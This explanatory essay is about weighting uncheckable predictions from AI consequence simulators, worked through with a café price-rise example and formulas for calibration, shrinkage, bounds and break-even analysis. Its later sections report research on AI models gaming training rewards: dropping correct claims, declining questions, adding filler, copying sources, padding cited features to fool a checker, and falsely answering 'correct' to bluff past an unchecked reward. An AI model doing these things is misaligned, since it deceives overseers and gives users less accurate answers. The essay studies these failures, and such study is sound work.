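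Suppose that exactly 10% of the café's regulars leave, and that a simulator gives each of them a 10% chance of leaving. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is

$$0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$$

which looks excellent. But Anna gets the same 10% as everyone else. The owner can use the figure to plan next year's sales, and it gives her no help in deciding which customers to speak to first.

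A method from October 2026 tries to give the simulator a better description of the individual. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, work from real conversations between people and chatbots:

1. A language model reads a conversation and writes a description of the user, covering the task and the user's habits, such as how they phrase requests.
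2. A simulator follows the description and has a new conversation with an assistant.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the simulated user with the real one and lists what the description missed.
4. The first model uses the list to rewrite the description.

Like Liang and colleagues' training method, this relies on hindsight, but the judge looks back at a past conversation rather than at the outcome of any advice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the simulator's resemblance to the real user rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round and to 6.10 after ten. Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model to write improved descriptions on the first attempt. Its descriptions scored 4.95, compared with 3.90 for GPT-5.5's.

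These scores measure how well a simulator can re-enact a conversation from a description of that same conversation. Mehri and colleagues tested prediction, which is harder, with 147 people who each had at least two conversations. They used a description of a person's habits in one conversation to simulate that person in another. This worked modestly better than using a stranger's habits. A stranger's habits also worked better than no description, so much of the improvement seems to come from making the simulator behave less like an assistant and more like people in general.

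In another test, a model had to pick which of four conversations was by the same person as a given conversation. It succeeded 51% of the time when it compared the new descriptions and 44% of the time when it read the full conversations, where guessing would give 25%. The descriptions therefore capture something personal, although the gain over the full conversations amounts to ten people out of 147. They also describe habits of talking to a chatbot, and how someone phrases a request is very different from how they will treat a sister who has confronted them about money.

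### Earlier answers that change later ones

A consequence simulator usually makes several predictions in a row, and each one can influence the next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this influence in 22 openly available models in November 2026. He wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and arranged them in 3,600 pairs. For each pair, he inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and measured how much the choice changed the probability of a yes to the second. The two versions differed only in that word, so it must have caused any change.

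In 21 of the models, the average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points. In the remaining one, a very small model, it was 71 points. The direction of the change varied, as some models tended to give a second answer that matched the first and others tended to give the opposite one. One model leaned towards the first answer in only 12% of pairs when instructed to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, but in 81% when instructed to be a helpful assistant.

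So if a simulator first answers that regulars will feel squeezed by the new price, that answer may make it more or less likely to predict that they will leave, for reasons unrelated to the café. The owner would see two predictions that seem to support each other. Armstrong inserted the first answers himself, and a model might react differently to answers it had generated. He also did not compare models with people, whose answers depend on the order of questions too, so the experiment does not show that models are worse in this respect.

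Armstrong removed most of the effect by deleting a single pattern from a model's internal activity. In a few models, this also changed many of the answers to questions asked on their own. A developer without access to a model's internals can ask each question in a separate conversation. This makes the forecast somewhat less realistic, because customers who feel squeezed really are more likely to leave, and separate conversations lose that connection. Asking the questions in both orders keeps the connection and shows how much the order matters. If the predicted chance that regulars will leave is 20% in one order and 35% in the other, the forecast is uncertain by at least 15 percentage points.

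### How much of a reaction belongs to the residual

The right target depends on the decision. The café owner mostly needs an average, because her profit depends on total sales and not on whether Anna or someone else stops coming. She also needs the spread if a few customers' reactions could cancel the gain, or if she cares about the pensioner who can no longer afford a daily coffee. Someone deciding whether to confront a relative needs the third target, because the outcome depends on how that one person reacts.

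An average reaction stays in the residual only until somebody collects data on it. The owner could charge £3.30 for a few weeks, and a developer could survey a few hundred people about a piece of advice before recommending it to thousands. Data can also show the spread of reactions, though measuring a rare reaction takes more people than measuring the average. A prediction of either one is a causal link that people can test on cases of the same kind.

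Nobody can sample the relative's reaction over the next year, and a trial run would change the relationship. We may later learn what the relative did, but a single outcome cannot show whether a 30% forecast was a good one. The studies of individuals also compared only survey answers and chatbot messages, which are much easier to predict than a year of family life, and even there the twins barely improved on a generic persona. On this evidence, nearly all of the difference between one person's long-term reaction and the average should count as residual.

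A judge can still know how often forecasts about relatives are wrong without knowing how a particular relative will react. Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 such forecasts and finds that 700 were right. The measured error rate for the next forecast is then 30%, give or take about 3 points. Insurers similarly rely on crash rates without knowing which customers will crash.

Statisticians have worked out how to combine a simulator with a limited amount of such follow-up. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study methods that use a model's predictions alongside human answers instead of replacing them. In the simplest version, the model predicts the reaction $f(X_i)$ of each of $N$ people, researchers observe the real reaction $Y_j$ of a smaller random sample of $n$, and the average error in that sample corrects the overall prediction:

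$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

Suppose a simulator predicts that 70% of 10,000 users will be glad they followed some advice. The developer contacts 200 of them at random. The simulator had predicted 71% for this group, but only 58% are glad. The correction is −13 points, and the estimate for all 10,000 becomes 57%, give or take about 7 points. This corrects for the simulator's bias, provided that the people who reply are typical of the rest.

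Most of the estimate's precision here comes from the real answers. With a large $N$ and the best possible weighting of the predictions, a simulator whose forecasts correlate at $r$ with individual reactions multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1 - r^2$. If $r$ is 0.20, as for the digital twins, 100 people plus the simulator give about as precise an estimate as 104 people without it. The correction makes it safe to use a poor simulator, but doesn't make the simulator's predictions more informative.

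After validation, a judge can know that three in ten forecasts like this one fail, but not whether this one will. That error rate can help the judge decide how much weight to give the forecast. However, it applies only to forecasts like those in the test. GPT-4's record on survey messages would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on field experiments, and accuracy in predicting reactions after a week may not carry over to reactions after a year. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers still have limited guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones.

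Validation also takes time, which is a problem for long-term reactions. Bickley points out that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, and successive models can perform quite differently on the same task, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The *Nature* study, published in July 2026, tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If a developer waits a year to learn how people's relatives reacted, the simulator whose error rate they measure may no longer be in use.

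## Theory and practice: how much weight the uncheckable part should get

A measured error rate shows how often forecasts of a certain kind fail, but someone who has to decide today still has to do something with the forecast in front of them. Suppose the café owner has tried the higher price for long enough to confirm the gain of £7.20 a day. The simulator also predicts a loss of goodwill among her regulars, on top of any lost sales, and values it at £10 a day. No search, record or calculation can confirm that figure. If she gives it a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the price rise is worth this many pounds a day:

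$$V(w) = 7.20 - 10w$$

The price rise looks good as long as she gives the loss a weight $w$ below 0.72, on a scale where 0 ignores the loss and 1 counts all of it. If the loss will either happen in full or not at all, $w$ is the probability that it will happen.

Analysts have several rules for choosing the weight, or for avoiding the choice.

| Rule | What happens to the predicted £10 loss | Net effect per day | Verdict |
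|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Counts as £0 | +£7.20 | Raise the price |
| Count the claim as false | Counts as £0 | +£7.20 | Raise the price |
| Shrink it towards a prior estimate of £0 | Counts as £2, if the simulator's reliability is 0.20 | +£5.20 | Raise the price |
| Shrink it towards a prior estimate of £8 | Counts as £8.40, at the same reliability | −£1.20 | Keep the old price |
| Report bounds | Could be anything from £0 to £10 | −£2.80 to +£7.20 | Open |
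| Discount it by checkability | Counts as £3 or £6 | +£4.20 or +£1.20 | Raise the price |
| Weight it by the harm of an error | Stays unchecked, and lowers a reliability score | None | None |
| Find the break-even point | Would have to exceed £7.20 | £0 at that point | Depends on the owner's view of the loss |
| Count it in full | Counts as £10 | −£2.80 | Keep the old price |

### Leaving the claim out, or counting it as false

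A judge who ignores the residual sets $w = 0$. Developers often apply this rule unintentionally. Extractors such as Claimify delete forecasts before anyone can weigh them. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instruct a language model to accept opinions and disclaimers without support. But zero is also an estimate, and seldom the best one. The rule would favour the price rise even if the simulator had predicted a loss of £1,000 a day.

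Counting unsettled claims as false, as VeriScore does, gives the owner the same verdict but lowers the simulator's score. *VetScore*, which checks answers to veterinary questions, similarly scores any claim without a citation as 0.

Under this rule, the verdict can depend on how the simulator phrases the claim. If there is no evidence either way, the judge marks "Regulars will resent the price rise" false and concludes that they won't mind. It would also mark "Regulars will not resent the price rise" false, and so conclude the opposite. Even for ordinary facts, a lack of support is weak evidence of falsehood. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

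### Shrinking the estimate

A judge with a record of the simulator's past performance can do better. The idea is to start from the average outcome in similar cases and move towards the simulator's figure only as far as its record justifies:

$$\hat{R} = \mu + \beta\,(s - \mu), \qquad \beta = r\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $s$ is the simulator's estimate, $\mu$ is the average for similar cases (the prior estimate), $r$ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_s$ are the spreads of the outcomes and the estimates. Insurers use similar formulas to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011) that donors should treat rough estimates of a charity's impact the same way.

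If outcomes and estimates vary equally, $\beta$ equals $r$. With a prior estimate of zero, the digital twins' correlation of 0.20 would then cut the £10 loss to £2. With GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 for group averages, and estimates that vary twice as much as outcomes, $\beta$ is 0.425 and the loss counts as £4.25. Both correlations come from studies of survey answers, so neither really applies to a café.

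When the simulator is unreliable, the verdict depends mostly on the prior estimate rather than the simulator's own figure. At $\beta = 0.20$, the verdict flips once the average loss in similar cases exceeds £6.50. It is right to rely on the prior here, but someone has to know that average. If nobody recorded how much goodwill other cafés lost after raising their prices, the judge has neither a prior estimate nor a reliability to put into the formula. Shrinking therefore works best for outcomes that people could check in other cases, and worst for the part of the residual that nobody ever records.

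### Reporting the best and worst case

The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting the whole range of answers that the evidence allows before adding any assumption about what is missing. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) he applied this to the effects of treatments, where nobody sees how a treated person would have fared untreated. The limits on the environmental audit, from 44% to 88% of predictions correct, follow the same reasoning. For a checked gain $G$ and an unchecked loss between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$,

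$$G - L_{\max} \;\le\; V \;\le\; G - L_{\min}$$

When both ends of the range have the same sign, the residual cannot change the decision. The café's range runs from −£2.80 to +£7.20 a day, so the owner needs a further principle, and reasonable principles give different answers. If she wants the best worst case, she keeps the old price, because raising it could lose her £2.80 a day. If she wants to minimise her largest possible regret, she raises the price, because she would regret at most £2.80 a day, whereas keeping the old price could mean giving up £7.20 a day if the goodwill loss turns out to be nothing.

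An owner of many similar cafés could instead raise the price in only some of them. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) shows that minimising the greatest regret can mean treating only some people. By that rule, a chain facing these bounds would raise the price in 72% of its cafés, which limits the greatest regret to about £2.02 per café per day. This share equals the weight at which the verdict changes, because both are the gain divided by the largest loss. The chain would also learn something by comparing the cafés that raised the price with those that didn't.

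The weak point is $L_{\max}$. The simulator's £10 is an estimate, and the true loss could be £30. If the owner raises her upper limit above £14.40, minimising regret also means keeping the old price. For many personal decisions, nobody can defend any upper limit, so the range is too wide to help.

### Fixed discounts for claims that are hard to check

Kannan and colleagues, who compared companies' promises to investors with what happened later, include a scoring rule in the instructions for their software. A claim $i$ gets an outcome score $o_i$ of 1 if the company delivered, 0.5 if it partially delivered, 0 if it did not deliver, and −0.5 if it reversed course. The weight $w_i$ is 1.0 for a directly verifiable claim, 0.6 for an indirectly verifiable one and 0.3 for an aspiration. The company's score is

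$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,o_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where both sums leave out indeterminate claims. The instructions describe the weights as modelling choices rather than a calibrated measure of credibility.

The tiers can change a company's score substantially. A company that broke one directly verifiable promise and fulfilled one aspiration scores 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 0.23, compared with 0.50 if the two had equal weight. Leaving out indeterminate claims can also make a large difference. With equal weights, the 703 settled claims in the study average 0.73, but the average falls to 0.51 if the 297 indeterminate claims count as zero. A company could get a perfect score with one kept promise and a hundred that nobody can settle, which is presumably why the instructions also call for the share of claims that could be assessed.

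These weights are meant for claims that someone has already settled, so the table above goes beyond their purpose by using them to discount an unsettled forecast in pounds. The result also depends heavily on the tier. At 0.6 the price rise still gains £1.20 a day, but if the owner could word the goodwill claim precisely enough for a weight of 1.0, the same forecast would count against the price rise, even though her regulars would be no angrier.

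Discounting forecasts that are hard to check could be justified if they were also wrong more often. A developer could test this by following up some of them at extra expense. The shrinking formula would then give the right weights, and there is no particular reason to expect 0.6 and 0.3. Without such a test, the discount treats effects as smaller because they are harder to measure.

### Weighting by the harm of an error

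*VetScore* weights each claim by the damage it could do. A language model grades the claim's harm potential $h$ from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), assuming that the claim is wrong and a vet acts on it. Another check gives $v = 1$ if the cited passages support the claim and $v = 0$ if they don't. The score for an answer is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i h_i^{\,p}\,(1 - v_i)}{\sum_i h_i^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

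The developers chose the exponent so that, with equal numbers of claims at all five grades, the claims graded 5 carry half the total weight. One claim about a dangerous drug dose then counts as much as about 50 harmless claims, such as the year a cited study was published.

Suppose a judge gives the café's confirmed gain a grade of 2 and the unconfirmed loss of goodwill a grade of 4. The weights are about 5.4 and 28.9, so the score is 0.16, compared with 0.50 if the weights were equal. The owner learns that most of what could go wrong is still unchecked, which helps her decide what to look into next. But a low score is no reason to prefer one price over the other.

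The harm grades are uncertain. Veterinary experts agreed less about harm (an agreement coefficient of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a passage supported a claim (0.62). With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, scores for single passages had a correlation of 0.760 with the experts' scores when the model's harm grades were included and 0.770 when they were left out. For the unnormalised total of unsupported harm, the grades raised the correlation from 0.666 to 0.740. So they are useful for finding the passages that contain the most unsupported risk, but of little use for ranking passages by the proportion of risk that has support. The method does not cover omissions, so an answer that leaves out a dangerous side effect is not marked down.

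### Asking how large the residual would have to be

Break-even analysis turns the question round. A judge calculates how large the unmeasured effect would have to be to change the decision, and then asks whether an effect of that size is believable:

$$L^* = G, \qquad w^* = \frac{G}{L}$$

US government agencies use this method when they can't put a figure on some effect of a regulation. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, recommends it. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, and an executive order of January 2025 directed the office to reinstate it. In 2012, the Justice Department used the method to calculate how many assaults its standards against sexual abuse in prisons would have to prevent to justify their cost.

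For the café owner, $L^*$ is £7.20 a day, or about £2,600 a year. She may not know whether goodwill is worth £10 a day, but she can probably say whether she would give up £2,600 a year to avoid annoying her regulars. The method also shows when she can skip that question. At an elasticity of −0.8, the price rise gains £24.80 a day, so even the full £10 loss wouldn't reverse the decision. At −1.4, the price rise loses money even if goodwill is ignored.

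The method leaves the final judgment to a person, who can get it wrong. Cass Sunstein, who once headed the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that it helps most when officials know a lower or upper limit for the missing value. It is also harder to use with several residuals, because the judge must consider their sum. Still, it is the only one of these rules that requires neither data nobody has nor a guess hidden in a weight. It seems the best choice for a single decision by someone who understands their situation.

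### Rewarding only what someone can measure

A judge making one decision can pick whichever rule suits the case, but a developer who uses the rule as a training reward will also change what the model does.

Economists have studied this problem in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A common example is a teacher who is paid by test results and stops teaching what the tests leave out.

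Their most striking result is that when an unmeasured task is essential, it can be best to pay no bonus for the measured one. Let $t_1$ be the effort on the measured task and $t_2$ the effort on the unmeasured one, and suppose the work is worthless when $t_2 = 0$. Suppose also that the worker cares only about total effort and will do a certain amount without a bonus. Any bonus for $t_1$ then moves all of the effort there. For example, if the value of the work is $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ and the worker has 10 units of effort, an even split is worth 5, while a bonus for $t_1$ reduces the value to 0. The result depends on the worker being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it sensibly, and it's unclear what would correspond to that in a language model.

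*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies a similar idea to machines. A person values many attributes of the world, but the machine's reward includes only some of them. If the attributes compete for the same resources, the machine can always increase its reward by sacrificing the ones left out. Under the paper's assumptions, it eventually drives these to their lowest possible level, and the person can end up worse off than if the machine had done nothing. The paper suggests either keeping the omitted attributes close to their present levels or letting the person revise the reward as the machine goes along.

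When a simulator is used for advice, rewarding it only for checkable claims gives it a reason to leave out everything else. Rewarding an adviser according to the simulator's checked predictions gives the adviser a reason to recommend actions whose harms cannot be checked. The café's price rise is such an action, since the extra revenue can be checked but the harm to people's feelings cannot. Giving claims less weight when they are harder to check creates a similar incentive, because describing a harm more vaguely would reduce its weight.

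### What models do when developers reward claims

Researchers have recently trained models with rewards for factual accuracy, but on questions about existing facts, not predicted consequences. Wang and colleagues gave an answer 1 point only if a language model found support for every claim in it, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward with a similar aim. In both experiments, the models' answers contained less information after training. For Wang and colleagues' model, Qwen3-4B, the number of correct claims is the total number of claims multiplied by the share that was correct.

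| Experiment | Claims per answer, before and after | Correct claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, biographies | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, biographies, only the answer checked | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, biographies, a summary of the reasoning checked too | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, general topics, only the answer checked | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |
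| Wang and colleagues, general topics, a summary of the reasoning checked too | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Whether shorter answers are worse depends on how accurate the original ones were. In biographies, most of the original claims were wrong, so shorter answers could remove many errors while losing few correct claims. On general topics, about 90% of the claims were already correct, and even the better version lost six correct claims per answer while removing about two incorrect ones.

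Wang and colleagues call this an evasive strategy. Their evaluation also counted an answer with no claims as correct, and their Qwen model learned to decline about 30% of the biography questions. Rewarding the number of claims made the answers longer again but produced the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. Having a language model reward the more informative of two answers didn't make the model's answers much longer.

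A more careful reward can avoid the loss. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage as well as precision, measuring coverage with a checklist of facts that the model should be able to recall. During training, the coverage reward rose from about 0.4 to 0.75 and the precision reward from 0.88 to nearly 0.98, while answers grew longer. The model was trained to raise both rewards, so these gains are weaker evidence than an independent test would be. And nobody can write such a checklist for the consequences a piece of advice will have next year.

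Rewarding supported claims can also encourage filler. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward with terms for precision, detail and overall quality:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{better than a reference answer})$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. An answer with four supported claims and two unsupported ones gets 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57, from the first term. Adding six true but irrelevant claims raises that to 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. The last term should discourage this, but when Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the method, the reward still rose with the amount of filler. About 36% of the model's biographies contained some. However, the other methods that wrote long answers produced filler at least as often, so the reward may have tolerated the habit without causing it. The relevance check was also right about only 55%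 of the claims it removed, so the true share is probably lower.

Amatya and colleagues tested five training methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Apart from one small gain and one result that came from one-sentence answers, they found no significant improvement over the untrained model. They trained the model only once with each method, and for the method with the filler they used about a tenth of the published amount of training. Their results show that the published gains are fragile, but don't rule out that such training can work.

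Models have also learned other ways to satisfy a checker. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models rewarded for staying faithful to a source learn to copy it, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. A consequence simulator could similarly learn to repeat published forecasts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explained which features had determined a result, and a weakened checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. The model learned to cite eight features when three had been decisive. Its explanations barely changed in length, so a developer watching only for short or padded answers would have missed the problem.

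A better checker helps only with what the reward covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained models won when judges applied the list of criteria used in training, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without the list. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale with a stronger checker, instead of 2.26. The remaining fall fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, since the criteria left things out.

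### Vagueness and forecasts of middling probability

There is less evidence that models become vaguer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained models to describe images, and found that rewards for the whole description led to shorter text with more missing facts. Its own method compares descriptions claim by claim and treats phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" as a way of gaming the reward. If a description contains $n_{\text{amb}}$ of these phrases and may use $n_{\text{free}}$ without penalty, the reward becomes

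$$R \cdot e^{-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $c$ sets the severity. The penalty is a sensible precaution for pictures, where the judge can look and see whether the awning is red. It would be harmful for forecasts, because "possibly" is often the most accurate thing to say about next year. Requiring a probability would deal with the vagueness and keep the doubt.

Liu and Wang attach such a confidence to every claim. In the last stage of training, an answer in an acceptable form earns

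$$\sum_{k}(z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. A claim with probability $q$ of being correct adds $q - 0.6$ on average, so making it pays only if the model is more than 60% sure. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. When Liu and Wang increased the deduction from 0.6 to 1.0, so that even a correct claim earned nothing, the model became conservative and covered fewer facts.

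The 60% threshold makes sense for a biography, but a consequence can matter at a much lower probability. A 40% chance of losing £10 of goodwill a day has an expected cost of £4 a day, more than half the café's gain. Under this reward, predicting that loss loses the model 0.2 points on average, so it learns to leave the prediction out.

Liu and Wang tried to reward accurate probabilities by adding a term based on the Brier score to the reward for correct claims, but about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. They got better results by training confidence separately, on pairs of answers with the same claims and different confidences. The final system still had only a modest ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. It gave a correct claim higher confidence than an incorrect one 66.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best version trained on the combined reward.

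### Paying for claims that nobody can check

If models omit whatever gets no reward, a developer might give some reward for the part that cannot be checked, but a model could then get that reward by making things up. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem, in which a model has to say whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward without a check. A model can therefore always get this reward on a buggy program by falsely answering "correct".

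Let $b$ be the payment for the unchecked answer, $r$ the payment for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the chance that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. The bluff earns $b$, and the honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. The training method reinforces answers that earn more than the average for the same question, so honesty should survive roughly when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models had a success rate of 0.735 before this training, so with $r = 1$, the reward for the unchecked answer must be less than 0.735. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty.

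Near the threshold, the result also depended on whether getting better at the task could raise the reward for honest answers. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with a real checker bluffed more at first, but then recovered to giving honest answers 68% to 85% of the time. In a control condition, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving at the task brought no extra reward. All of those models collapsed into bluffing. On one set of puzzles, the researchers could still read the truth from a collapsed model's internal activity, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell what was true.

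Rewarding the checkable answer too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, and reported bugs in the rest. A simulator with a similar reward might make precise forecasts where the correct answer is that nobody knows.

If the same comparison holds for predicted consequences, the discounts for checkability become dangerous when used as training rewards. Suppose a simulator earns 1 for a forecast that later proves right and 0.6 for one that nobody can check. If it gets half of its checkable forecasts right, it does better by making uncheckable ones. If uncheckable forecasts earned 0.3 instead, it would do better by making checkable ones. These experiments used models of at most about 4 billion parameters and questions with definite answers, so the exact threshold may not carry over, but the basic incentive doesn't depend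 on model size.

A judge that rewards the uncheckable part according to how convincing it sounds would be worse than one that gives it a fixed reward, because it would reward inventing convincing stories. It would also bring back the problem that hindsight ratings were meant to solve, in which a model gains approval by raising expectations. A developer can avoid much of this by using different weights for decisions and for training. When making a decision, the owner should count the goodwill loss at its best estimate, even if that estimate is poor. When training the simulator, the developer can withhold the reward for a forecast until somebody observes the outcome. Following up a random 10% of resolvable forecasts and multiplying their rewards by ten gives the same average reward as following up all of them, though with more noise.

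That leaves forecasts that no observation can settle. The developer could require the simulator to list them in a separate section that doesn't affect its reward, and take their weights from past cases or from the user. Training would then give the simulator no incentive to exaggerate these forecasts, but also none to list them well.

### Consequences too remote for anyone to estimate

Some philosophers think the uncheckable part includes nearly all of an act's consequences. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, points out that many ordinary acts change who will be born. Delaying a couple by a few minutes can lead them to conceive a different child, with different descendants for as long as there are people. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, out of compassion, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have known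 this, and we are in the same position with nearly everything we do. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so Lenman concludes that they give us almost no evidence about which act has the best results overall.

One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. We have no more reason to expect a future dictator from one act than from the other, so the expected difference is zero and the visible effects decide. Suppose the café's price rise also has an unknown remote effect, equally likely to be good or bad, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of £1,000 a day. The expected gain is still £7.20. But the chance that raising the price turns out better overall is only

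$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.20}{1000}\right) \approx 50.3\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Someone who cares about expected value will find this reply sufficient. Lenman doesn't. He doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the possibilities as equally likely, and thinks that even if it did, the visible effects would give us only a very weak reason to act.

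Tyler Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, replies that the reason is stronger when the visible effects are larger. Uncertainty about the distant future gives us no reason to let terrorists destroy a city, though it may be a reason for modesty when the visible difference is small, as in the café. The problem also affects almost every moral view, not only those that judge acts solely by their results, since almost all give consequences some weight.

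In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts the cancelling argument for some cases and rejects it for others. When someone decides whether to help an elderly person across the road, any story about how helping could lead to a distant disaster applies just as well to not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and argues that we can treat such effects as equally likely either way. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large indirect benefits and other specific reasons to expect large indirect harms, but no good way to weigh them. Her example is a donation that saves children from malaria, which may change the size of a population. Researchers have studied whether such a change helps or harms people, but they disagree. Our inability to compare these effects doesn't show that they cancel.

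A judge can use this distinction to decide whether to leave out part of a prediction. A regular who moves to another café because of the price might meet her future husband there, but she might equally have met him by staying, so the owner can give that effect no weight. But a price rise is more likely to cause resentment than an unchanged price, and the difficulty of measuring resentment is no reason to expect as much of it if the price stays the same. A judge who ignores it because "nobody can know the future" is applying an argument that works only for symmetrical effects.

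For complex cases, Greaves considers whether a rational person might have a range of probabilities for the remote effects instead of a single one. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen examines a rule that permits an option whenever no alternative is better under every probability in the range. He argues that under this rule we might be unable to say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the rule rather than to change their donations. The rule would also permit the café owner to charge either price if she considers every goodwill loss from £0 to £10 possible. She would then have to choose on other grounds, such as which price would be easier to reverse.
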